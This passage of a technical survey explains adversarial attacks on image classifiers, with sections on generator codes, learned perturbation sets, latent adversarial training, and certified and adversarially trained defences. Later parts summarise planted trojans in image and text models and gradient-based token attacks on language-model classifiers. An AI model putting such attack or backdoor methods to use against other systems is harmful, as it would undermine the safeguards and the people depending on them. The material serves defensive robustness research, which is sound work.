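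The bounds used for drawing are far larger than those used for training:

| Dataset | ℓ2 bound in training | ℓ2 bound in generation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 30 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 40 |

The larger bound of 30 hardly restricts a CIFAR-10 picture, since turning any such picture uniform grey takes an ℓ2 change of at most 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28. On ImageNet, the bound of 40 is less than a third of the typical distance of 130 between two photographs, so the random seed may still contribute a good deal to the result. In another experiment, however, Santurkar and colleagues started from real photographs and used a bound of 300, where the maximum possible distance between two pictures of that size is about 388. PGD turned the photographs into pictures that resembled whichever class was targeted.

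The robust classifier's ImageNet pictures did well on one standard measure of quality and badly on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when a standard classifier labels the pictures confidently and the set is varied, was 259, compared with 233 for the GAN BigGAN. But their Fréchet inception distance from real pictures was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are "essentially adversarial examples", which often produce confident answers from other classifiers too. The high Inception Score may therefore partly reflect an attack on the scoring network. The samples in the paper do look like their classes, even though the ImageNet classifier that produced them was only 45% accurate.

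The later paper *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes a single model trained from the start to classify pictures, resist perturbations and generate pictures. Its training brings real, attacked and generated pictures to similar levels of energy, a number that is low for inputs the model treats as likely.

### Drawing with a network that has had no adversarial training

The attacker can also change how the search represents the picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, wrote a perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions and found that attacks then produced recognisable shapes instead of noise. They used this to generate images from pretrained classifiers by attacking towards a chosen label. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed the method for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with written descriptions.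 CLIP turns the picture and the text into two vectors rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, and the search makes the vectors' directions as similar as possible.

The picture is

I = ½ + ½ · tanh( P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄ )

where P_r is an r × r grid of colour values, enlarged to 224 × 224 before the addition. P₁ is a single colour across the whole picture, and P₂₂₄ has a separate value for every pixel. The search adjusts all the grids together.

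Any picture that the sum can produce is also available to an ordinary pixel search, because P₂₂₄ alone can make it. The difference is in which pictures gradient ascent reaches first. Take a row of four pixels and just two grids, one with a value for each pixel and one with a single value added to all four. Suppose that the gradient with respect to the pixels is (+1, −1, +1, −1). The shared value receives the sum of these, which is zero, so a step of size α changes each pixel by α. If the gradient is (+1, +1, +1, +1), the shared value receives 4, and the same step raises each pixel by 5α. The search therefore moves further in directions where neighbouring pixels change together, which favours large shapes over fine noise. (The tanh is left out here for simplicity.)

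Fort and Whitaker also shift the picture by up to 56 pixels and add random noise, averaging the gradient over 32 of these copies and three CLIP models. This stops the search from relying on a pattern that works only in one exact position. In one example, plain pixel ascent gave noise-like patterns, the copies and multiple models added some structure, and the resolution grids made the picture coherent. The full search takes 100 steps. Quality varies between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models work badly for no obvious reason. The evidence is mostly sample pictures, with no human study.

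This formula is closely related to the pixel term in the attack by Song and colleagues, g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ). If the generated picture is uniform grey and ε_attack is 0.5, the two have the same form, with τ written as a sum of grids. Every picture is within 0.5 of grey in ℓ∞, so perturbing grey can produce any picture, and the perturbative search becomes a way to make a picture from scratch. But grey has no true label, so it can't be a starting picture in A_p.

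### A recognisable picture and a misclassified one

None of these searches is guaranteed to produce an error. When Santurkar and colleagues use a robust classifier to generate a dog and people also call the resulting picture a dog, f(x) and o(x) agree. This is true even if the search starts from a photograph of a cat, because PGD has changed the true label along with the classifier's answer. The result is therefore outside both A_p and A_u. If the search starts from noise and uses an ordinary classifier, the classifier may confidently label the result a dog when people see only a pattern. Song and colleagues call such inputs, which lie outside O, fooling images.

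To produce an error without a generator, an attacker could use a second network c to draw the picture, and minimise

−log f(y_target | x) − λ · log c(y_source | x)

over the pixels, where c is adversarially trained or the picture is a sum of grids. This resembles the AC-GAN search, with c taking over the generator's job of making the picture look like the source class. Santurkar and colleagues and Fort and Whitaker aim for pictures that match a requested class or description, so their results don't show how well this combined search would work.

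The search's success would probably depend on f. If f is an ordinary classifier, the search could use c to draw a convincing 3 and add a faint pattern that makes f classify it as an 8, which is in effect what AdvDiff does. If f is robust, raising its score for "8" tends to add parts of an 8 to the 3 that c is drawing. The result could be a real error by f or a digit that people can't agree on, and only human judges could tell which.

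## Perturbing a code or an activation instead of the pixels

Most synthesised errors are far in pixels from any picture an attacker could start from, but they can be very close to a starting point in the generator's code. The attack by Song and colleagues generates an ordinary picture g(z⁰, y) from a random code z⁰, then searches nearby codes for an error. This is a perturbative attack, except that the starting picture comes from a generator and a soft bound applies to the code.

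Song and colleagues use one linear argument to explain why both kinds of attack succeed. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes according to whether a score s(x) is positive, and the score is roughly linear, with a weight wᵢ for each of the n pixels. The most damaging change of size ε moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then changes by

ε · ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| )

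which is about ε·n if the weights are about 1 in size. Each pixel contributes little, but there are many pixels. Now treat the generator and the classifier as a single function from codes to scores, s(g(z, y)). If this function is also roughly linear, with a weight vⱼ for each of the m code entries, then moving every entry by ε changes the score by ε times the sum of the |vⱼ|, or about ε·m.

Perturbing a code can change the classifier's score more than perturbing the pixels, even though a code is much shorter than a picture. Each code entry affects many pixels, and its weight is the sum of those effects on the score. Suppose each of 784 pixels has a weight of 0.01. Moving them all by 0.05 changes the score by 0.39. Now suppose the code has 100 entries, and raising any one of them by 1 brightens 50 pixels by 0.4 each. Each entry then has a weight of 0.2, so raising all of them by 0.1 changes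 the score by 2. The code attack has a larger effect here because it changes the picture more, by about 0.26 per pixel on average rather than 0.05.

The argument assumes an ideal generator, whose pictures always belong to the requested class, and a classifier that labels all the starting pictures correctly. It also holds only for changes small enough that the combined function stays close to linear.

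### How far a picture moves when its code does

A picture can move at most L times as far as its code, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues estimate L at about 14.5 for BigGAN's jeeps. If the code has 100 numbers, changing each by 0.1 moves the code by 1 in ℓ2. The picture could then move by up to 14.5, well beyond 3, the largest bound in their robustness tests.

L gives only the upper limit, and many code changes move the picture much less. Distance in code and distance in pixels can also rank changes differently. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel is nearly the largest possible change in ℓ∞, but a generator that has learned to vary a digit's position may need only a small code change to produce that shift.

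Fawzi and colleagues measured both distances for a generator of SVHN house numbers whose codes have 100 entries. For a quarter of the generated pictures, changing the code by at most 0.61% of a typical code's length was enough to change the answer of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. A typical code has a length of about 10, so this is a change of at most 0.061, or about 0.006 per entry if spread evenly. For a quarter of the pictures, the generator could produce another picture that got a different answer and was within 3.1% of a typical picture's length, measured in pixels.

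The general theorem about smooth generators also gives a bound closer to the measurements for these networks in code than in pixels. It guarantees that, for any classifier, a change of at most 1.6% of the code's length can alter the classifier's answer on at least a quarter of the pictures. That is less than three times the change the ResNet-18 needed. The corresponding bound in pixels is 36% of the picture's length, more than ten times the measured 3.1%. Unlike the code bound, the pixel bound depends on an estimate of how smooth the generator is, and that estimate may be too cautious.

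### Finding the code of a real picture

An attacker who wants to start from a photograph x needs a code that reproduces it. A GAN has no built-in way to find one, so the attacker searches for the code z that minimises ‖g(z) − x‖. The result is usually approximate, because the generator cannot produce every picture and the search may stop at a poor match.

Other generators make this easier. A normalizing flow is a network whose steps can all be reversed, so each picture has an exact code. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) uses one on CIFAR-10 to search for the most damaging code in an ℓp ball around a training picture's own code. With an ℓ∞ ball, this is PGD that clips code entries instead of pixels. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) introduces DiffAttack, which runs a diffusion model's denoising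 process backwards from the photograph, as the 2026 attacks on photographs do, and perturbs the partly noisy result. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, this was the first use of a diffusion model to make adversarial examples. To keep the picture's layout, DiffAttack also has a loss term that preserves the model's self-attention, its record of how parts of the picture relate to each other.

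An attacker can also search in code while still measuring distance in pixels. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, encode a photograph with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and adjust the code to raise a classifier's loss. They add the penalty

(1/n) Σᵢ max( |x_adv,i − xᵢ| − ε, 0 )

where x_adv is the decoded picture. This has the same form as the L₁ term of Song's attack, except that the sum runs over pixels and not code entries. The penalty is soft because the decoder is nonlinear. Clipping the code would not correspond to any particular pixel bound, and clipping the picture and encoding it again would disturb the code.

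Shaar and colleagues made adversarial pictures against a ResNet-50 with ε at 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet bound, and tried them on nine classifiers, including the ResNet-50 itself. The pictures succeeded 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best of seven earlier attacks. On one vision transformer, which has a very different design, they succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best earlier attack. The changes were mostly smooth and spread over large areas, which probably helps them work on networks that respond differently to fine noise.

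Synthesised pictures can be far from a test set even when distance is measured between codes instead of pixels. Two random codes of 100 normal numbers are typically about 14 apart, while changing every entry of a code by 0.1 moves it a distance of 1. The probability that a random code is within 0.1 of another in every entry is about 10⁻¹²⁵. If the codes of test pictures are spread out like random ones, an attack that starts from them and changes each entry by at most 0.1 will reach practically none of the pictures that a search from random codes finds.

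The result changes if the starting set T includes the generator's ordinary output. Then every error the search finds within its code bound has a suitable starting picture, g(z⁰, y), as long as people and the classifier both label that picture y. With this starting set and distance, a perturbative attack can produce the same inputs as the synthetic one, because the two are the same search.

### Learned perturbation sets

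A code bound is only useful for testing if the pictures inside it are ones that a classifier ought to treat alike. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train a generator for this purpose. It takes a picture x as well as a code z and returns an altered version of x. The allowed changes are

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The ordinary norm ball is the special case g(z, x) = x + z. At the other extreme, a generator that ignored x would produce the same set for every picture, and searching that set would be a synthetic attack.

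Wong and Kolter train the generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, on pairs of pictures, such as a photograph and the same photograph in fog. During training, an encoder maps both pictures to a range of codes, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the altered picture from the original and one of those codes. Another network predicts a range of codes from the original alone, and the training objective keeps the two ranges close. At test time there is no altered picture to encode, so the codes of real alterations must lie in a ball whose position and shape depend only on the original.

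To check the result on a pair (x, x̃) that the generator has not seen, they solve

minimise over ‖z‖ ≤ ε the distance between g(z, x) and x̃

If the minimum is small, the set contains a close copy of the real alteration. This is called the necessary subset property, and a model that does well enough on the training objective provably has it. The property doesn't guarantee that everything in the set is a realistic alteration, or that every picture in it keeps its label.

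Wong and Kolter trained one such generator on CIFAR-10 pictures with twelve kinds of corruption, including blur, weather effects and pixelation. They ran PGD on the code to train and test classifiers. Half of the real corruptions had codes within radius 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2.

| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Under attack, radius 3.9 | Under attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
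| Ordinary | 95.2% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted pictures | 90.6% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ ball in pixels | 89.7% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The last classifier had an advantage because it trained on the same set the test came from. Even so, it lost less than one percentage point on clean pictures, while the classifier trained on a pixel ball lost more than five. It also scored 89.9% on three kinds of corruption missing from the training pairs, compared with 80.3% for the other.

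The same method works when nobody can write the allowed changes as a formula. Wong and Kolter learned a set of lighting changes from photographs of a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. They then trained a network to identify the materials in a scene. Under the most damaging lighting in the set, its accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for a network trained directly on the photographs.

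### Projecting a picture onto the generator's range

A learned set replaces the pixel ball. Fawzi and colleagues instead ask how pixel distances behave when the attacker must stay within a generator's output and when the attacker may leave it. For a generated picture x = g(z), they define

r_in(x) = the distance from x to the nearest generated picture that gets a different answer from f

r_unc(x) = the distance from x to the nearest picture of any kind that gets a different answer from f

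The first is the in-distribution robustness, r_in, and the second is the unconstrained robustness, r_unc. Both are distances between pictures. The second search includes every picture in the first, so r_unc can't be larger than r_in, but it may be far smaller for an ordinary classifier.

Their Theorem 2 concerns a modified classifier, f̃. Given any picture x′, it finds the generated picture g(z*) closest to x′ and returns f's answer for that picture:

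f̃(x′) = f(g(z*)), where z* minimises ‖g(z) − x′‖

If x′ is itself a generated picture, the closest one is x′, so f̃ and f agree on everything the generator can make. The two classifiers therefore have the same r_in. The theorem states that for f̃

r_unc(x) ≥ ½ · r_in(x)

To prove it, take a generated picture x and any picture x′ to which f̃ gives a different answer. Let g(z*) be the generated picture closest to x′. Since x is also a generated picture, it can't be closer to x′ than g(z*) is:

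‖x′ − g(z*)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖

Going from x to g(z*) by way of x′ is at least as long as going directly, so

‖x − g(z*)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − g(z*)‖ ≤ 2 · ‖x − x′‖

g(z*) is a generated picture that f classifies differently from x, so it is at least r_in(x) away from x. Hence ‖x − x′‖ is at least r_in(x)/2, whichever x′ the attacker chooses.

The two parallel squares of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that the factor of one half cannot be improved. If a generator outputs exactly the two squares and a classifier labels both correctly, then r_in = 2 for a point directly opposite the other square. The projecting classifier changes its answer midway between the squares, at a distance of 1, which is half of r_in.

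For a classifier that projects, the two kinds of robustness are therefore within a factor of two of each other. If a pixel attack changes the classifier's answer by moving a generated picture a distance of 0.5, the generator can produce a picture with a different answer at most 1 away from the original. This is close to a yes to the some-error question in both directions, but the result has several limits.

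The result does not apply to f before the modification. Fawzi and colleagues compared the two distances for ordinary networks. The table gives the distance within which the network's answer changes for a quarter of the generated pictures, as a share of a typical picture's length. The ratios are calculated from those figures.

| Pictures | Classifier | In-distribution | Unconstrained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
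| SVHN | LeNet, a small early design | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.8 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4.2 |

On SVHN, the ratio falls towards 2 as the networks get more complex, which Fawzi and colleagues interpret as agreeing with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the ratio doesn't follow that pattern, and adversarial training reduced it far more than changing the network's design did, mostly by increasing the unconstrained distance tenfold.

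The theorem also doesn't help against synthetic attacks. Because f̃ assigns every generated picture the same label as f does, searching that generator's codes finds the same errors in both. Like the theorem about smooth generators, it concerns changes of label, which need not be errors.

Finally, f̃ requires an exact projection, but in practice a program must search for z*, which involves the same difficulties as finding the code of a real photograph. A photograph that the generator cannot reproduce may be projected onto a picture of something else, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover such starting pictures.

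### Perturbing activations

A classifier has internal codes of its own. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list, called activations, and passes them on. Write φ for the layers up to some point in the network and ψ for the rest, so that the classifier's scores are ψ(φ(x)). Adversarial training perturbs the input and uses the loss at ψ(φ(x + δ)). Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations and uses

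minimise over the parameters the average of the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( ψ(φ(x) + δ), y )

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) perturbs a network's activations during training to prepare it for attacks that its developers have not thought of. The perturbed activations stand in for unknown inputs, and the method does not assume that an attacker can change the activations directly.

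An input affects the classifier's answer only through its activations. Suppose an unknown input x* has the same true label as a training picture x, and its activations are within ε of those of x. If the later layers answer correctly for all activations within ε of those of x, the classifier must label x* correctly, however far apart the two pictures are in pixels and however x* was made.

For example, suppose a layer receives four pixels and computes the average of the left pair, the average of the right pair and the average of all four. The picture (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) gives the activations (0.35, 0.80, 0.575). The picture (0.60, 0.10, 0.90, 0.70) gives the same activations, although two of its pixels differ by 0.40. Training on a ball around the first picture's activations, however small, therefore also covers the second picture.

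Real layers discard less, and an unforeseen input may fall outside the ball. If a classifier classifies a synthesised 3 as an 8, its last layers may already represent the picture much as they represent real 8s, in which case the ball would have to be very large to include it. At an earlier layer, the 3 may still be close to other 3s, but the activations there also keep more of the irrelevant detail that separates pictures in pixel space. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and found that the choice matters a good deal. They also found no principled way to choose the size of the ball, because a distance between activations has no obvious meaning.

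### Activations that no input produces

The same ball also contains activations that no picture could cause. In the toy layer, the third number is always the average of the first two. A perturbation from (0.35, 0.80, 0.575) to (0.35, 0.80, 0.625) is only 0.05 long, but it breaks that rule, so no picture could cause an error at the new point. Activation attacks can therefore exaggerate a classifier's weakness, and a developer who trains against them may lose some accuracy preventing errors that could never occur.

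Casper and colleagues accept this in order to cover inputs they cannot find. To keep the perturbed activations plausible, they clip them to the range seen in the current batch of training examples. Clipping removes extreme values, but it would not exclude the impossible point in the toy layer, because 0.625 is an ordinary value.

Some network designs can produce every activation if the input is unrestricted. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves this for a common block that computes F(N(x)) + x, where N rescales its input to a limited size and F is any continuous function. Because N(x) is bounded, the size of F(N(x)) never exceeds some M. An input x produces a chosen output a if x = a − F(N(x)). The right-hand side maps a ball of radius M + ‖a‖ + 1 into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some x in the ball satisfies this equation. The paper also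 proves that plain networks with ReLU or GeLU activation functions do not have this property in general.

The theorem places no limit on the numbers in x, but pixels must lie between 0 and 1. The required input might therefore not be a valid image, and even if it is, it may look like static.

Text inputs are even more restricted. A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, so there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The paper proves that, for randomly initialised weights and after ordinary training, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the steered activations is zero. Prompts produce only isolated points in the continuous space of activations, and shifting one of these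 points almost never gives another.

Strictly, the same is true of image files, which store each pixel as one of 256 levels. That no input produces an activation exactly is therefore a weak objection to training on it. It matters more whether some real input comes close enough to cause the same error, a question Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

### Latent adversarial training on pictures and text

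Casper and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They planted eight trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong label. Four were patches of 64 × 64 pixels, and four were natural features that already appeared in some photographs. They then trained the network further on clean photographs, perturbing the pixels, the activations near the end of the network, or the activations at random. None of these methods used the triggers.

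The test used 18 attacks from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, leaving out PGD and the fast gradient sign method because they resemble the training attacks. Each training method was run with several perturbation sizes, which gave a range of trade-offs between accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy under attack. Latent adversarial training produced all of the best trade-offs. Its improvement in the area under the curve of best trade-offs was 68% greater than pixel training's for both the unforeseen attacks and the patch trojans. For the natural-feature trojans, the advantage was only 1.5%.

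Most of the networks trained on pixel perturbations became more vulnerable to the 18 attacks. But the comparison somewhat favours the latent method, because Casper and colleagues tried several layers for it and kept one that performed well. All 18 attacks also start from test photographs, so the experiment does not measure resistance to synthesised pictures.

Their text classifier had to recognise passages that describe somebody being injured. A token cannot change by a small amount, so even the ordinary method perturbed activations, in this case the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input). Latent training perturbed the third of 24 hidden layers. It improved results 1.1% more than embedding training did on texts that people had written to fool such classifiers, and 1.0% more on planted trojans. It did best where accuracy and robustness were evenly balanced, but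 it was not always better. In a test on a language model that writes text, embedding training removed trojans better on one of two datasets, and every method made the trojans more persistent at some settings.

Later work compares activation training with training on real text attacks. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned three language models into film-review classifiers and attacked them with greedy coordinate gradient, which appends a string of tokens to the review and uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

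| Model | No defence | Trained on token attacks | Trained on perturbed embeddings | Trained on perturbed hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% |

Training on activations protected best against token attacks, even though it used none. Each training step on the Llama model also took about 1/22 of the computation that token attacks required. He and colleagues note that token training might improve with more rounds, so part of its disadvantage may be due to the computation it needs. The attack only adds text to the review, which makes it closer to a perturbation than to a text synthesised from scratch.

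They also developed a defence that takes less compute. It keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to its activations, which they tested at different token positions and layers. On Pythia, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with only the last token defended, and 26% with the last twenty defended. The attacker controls several tokens, and attention carries their influence to the final one, so an activation ball at a single position misses much of what the attacker can do. Corrections in the last layers also worked poorly, because by then the attack has passed through most of the network and a small correction is unlikely to remove it.

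In these experiments the perturbation changes the answer in whatever way raises the loss most. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version, in which the perturbation is designed to cause a particular harmful behaviour. The developer then has to know which behaviour to prevent, but still doesn't need an input that causes it.

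## Whether a defence against one attack holds against the other

Training on perturbed activations can protect a classifier from attacks that its developers never ran. Most defended classifiers have been trained or proven to resist only pixel perturbations, so only an experiment can show whether they also resist synthesised images. The earliest experiments used small classifiers of digits and faces.

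### Certified classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues and the other by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong. For each digit, they synthesised 1,000 pictures that the classifier got wrong, without adding a pixel perturbation, and asked people what the pictures showed.

| Classifier | Most digits that any perturbation of up to 0.1 could fool | Synthesised errors that people accepted |
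|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Kolter and Wong | 5.8% | 88.8% |

These results are consistent with the certificates. Kolter and Wong's certificate covers 94.2% of the digits. For a certified 3, it proves that the classifier labels every picture within 0.1 of it in ℓ∞ as a 3. If people read a synthesised picture as a 3 and the classifier labels it an 8, that picture must therefore be more than 0.1 away from every certified 3. A perturbative attack with a bound of 0.1 could produce it only by starting from a 3 that the classifier gets right but that isn't certified, and such pictures make up at most 5.8% of all the digits.

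So the certificate restricts where the synthesised errors can lie, but not how many there can be outside the certified balls. On MNIST, even a one-pixel shift moves an image outside a ball of radius 0.1 around the original.

The balls could still contain invariance-based errors, but these are unlikely at a radius of 0.1, because the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand usually kept their label even at 0.3.

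The 88.8% and 5.8% success rates measure different things, so they don't show that synthesis is fifteen times as effective. The 5.8% is a share of existing digits, including those on which no attack can fool the classifier. The synthetic search restarts until it finds a picture that fools the classifier, so the 88.8% is the share of those pictures that people accepted. Suppose a classifier errs on only one in a million generated 3s, and all the errors lie in one corner of the code space. A search with enough restarts could return 1,000 pictures from that corner, and if people accepted 888 of them, the success rate would be 88.8%, which a far worse classifier could also get.

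This may be why the two classifiers have such similar scores even though one certificate leaves six times as many digits exposed as the other. The rate depends heavily on the quality of the generator's images, and for both classifiers it was lowest for the digit 1. To compare the defences, a tester would need to measure the share of starting codes from which a search of fixed length finds a misclassified image that people accept.

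Song and colleagues also point out that they have not broken either defence, since the certificates cover only bounded perturbations. But they showed that a classifier can have a strong certificate on nearly all of its digits and still make errors that a generator can find.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

They ran a similar test on three adversarially trained networks, this time using a targeted attack with 100 pictures for each pair of intended and wrong labels.

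| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | PGD success | Synthesis success | Synthesis success with a pixel term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD bounds were 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other two. Song and colleagues caution that the PGD figures are not directly comparable with theirs, because PGD had a small bound and could aim for any wrong label. The second difference favours PGD, since an attack is easier when any wrong label counts. The denominators are still a problem, because every synthesised picture in the table had fooled its network before anybody judged it. The house-number network was also a weak test of the defence, as PGD already fooled it more than half the time.

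Testing several classifiers on the same pictures gives a better comparison. Song and colleagues took the pictures that fooled Mądry and colleagues' network, kept those that people accepted, and used them to test five classifiers that had played no part in the search. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Synthesised digits | Synthesised digits with a pixel term |
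|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, certified | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong, certified | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

The two ResNets give the most useful comparison. Adversarial training improved accuracy by one percentage point on purely synthesised digits, and by eleven points when the attack had also perturbed the pixels by up to 0.3. So adversarial training protected the ResNet against the pixel perturbation but did very little against the synthesis.

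Most of these pictures were not hard to classify, since a network of the same design as the victim, but with ordinary training, got 95.1% of them right. This doesn't show that ordinary training is safer, because the attack had chosen the pictures to fool the victim. Both certified classifiers did worse on the pictures than the undefended networks did, but they were also less accurate on ordinary digits. Kolter and Wong's classifier lost another 21 percentage points when the attack added a pixel perturbation of up to three times the certified radius.

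### Training on pixels, on codes or on both

Song and colleagues attribute both kinds of attack to covariate shift, meaning that a classifier trained on one distribution of pictures is not guaranteed to work on another. If the cause is the same, training against either attack might help with both.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by attacking a generator's codes. A generator can only approximate most photographs, so they first built a dataset that it could reproduce exactly. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they found the code whose picture matched it best and replaced the photograph with that picture. This gave 69,480 training pictures and 7,200 test pictures, each with a known code.

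They trained a ResNet-50 in several ways on these pictures and attacked the resulting models with 50-step PGD. The pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and the code attack could change each entry of a picture's code by up to 0.02.

| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Under pixel attack | Under code attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| On pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
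| On code attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| On both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against one attack gave hardly any protection against the other. Pixel training raised accuracy under the code attack by about seven points, and code training did practically nothing against the pixel attack. Training on both kept almost all of the protection against pixel attacks and about three quarters of that against code attacks. It was also more accurate than pixel training alone on unattacked pictures.

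Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, ran the same comparison on two other datasets. (Their paper also has ImageNet figures, but these match Lin and colleagues' almost exactly and are not separate evidence.)

| Training | MNIST, pixel attack | MNIST, code attack | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
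| Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| On pixel attacks | 95.51% | 15.53% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| On code attacks | 2.11% | 96.78% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| On both | 95.70% | 96.03% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

The pattern is the same, and it is very clear on MNIST. Training on either attack almost completely stopped that attack but left the other nearly as effective as before. Code training left both networks slightly weaker against pixel attacks than ordinary training did. Training on both attacks again kept nearly all of each protection, so the two defences do not seem to conflict.

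All these code attacks start from the code of a given picture and may move it only a little, whereas a synthetic attack may start from any code, including one near a test picture's. A network that fails against the limited attack therefore also fails against the synthetic one, but resisting the limited attack is not enough to show that it resists both. The 96.78% that code training achieved on MNIST applies only to errors near the codes of test digits, and a search from random codes might still find many elsewhere.

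Some of the lost accuracy may not come from errors by the classifier, since changing a code can change what a picture shows. Xiao and colleagues set their code bounds by the quality of the generated pictures, which is a looser safeguard than asking people to label them.

### Changes along the manifold and changes off it

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) studied the direction in which each attack moves a picture, which may help explain why so little protection carries over. They made a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with each letter randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they knew exactly how each picture was generated, they also knew the data manifold exactly.

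They attacked test letters with PGD at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, then searched for the point on the manifold closest to each attacked letter. This was nearly always the original letter, so PGD had moved the picture almost at right angles to the manifold. Attacks on handwritten characters gave the same result, although the manifold in that case was only an estimate. An attack on the code, by contrast, stays on the manifold. It might rotate the letter, make it bolder, or remove the tail of a handwritten 8.

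The two kinds of robustness also depended differently on test error. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures, which produced a wide range of test errors. Code attacks succeeded less often on networks with lower test error, but pixel attacks succeeded about as often whatever the test error, except against adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new pictures correctly. An on-manifold example is a picture that the data distribution could have produced, so misclassifying it is an ordinary test error, one that an attacker has deliberately searched for.

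The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing, where the generator's errors resembled real test errors less closely. A more accurate classifier leaves fewer errors for a synthetic attack to find, but the attack needs only one, so a low test error doesn't guarantee that a search will fail. In Gilmer and colleagues' two-spheres experiment, PGD that stayed on the sphere found errors in a network that had made none on 20 million random points.

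If on-manifold errors are test errors, training on them should make a classifier more accurate. It did so on the letters, especially when there were few training pictures, and in the experiments of Lin and colleagues. But on CIFAR-10, the code-trained network of Xiao and colleagues was 78.93% accurate on unattacked pictures, compared with 91.80% after ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks as the manifold becomes harder to approximate, which may explain the lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

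Pixel training makes the task harder, because the network also has to learn patterns that look like random noise. On the letters, a network trained this way needed roughly one and a half to two times as many pictures to reach the accuracy of an ordinarily trained one.

### A worked example with two directions

Xiao and colleagues explain the lack of transfer with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each of two classes follows a normal distribution, and the classifier learns the mean and the spread. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, which grows as an input becomes less typical of its class. Moving an input a distance t away from the mean in a direction where the data have variance λ raises the loss by t²/(2λ).

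Suppose the variance is 4 in one direction, which represents the manifold, and 0.01 in another, which represents a way off it. A change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.00125 in the first direction and by 0.5 in the second, 400 times as much. An attacker with a fixed pixel budget will therefore use nearly all of it on the second direction, so adversarial training will expose the classifier almost entirely to changes off the manifold.

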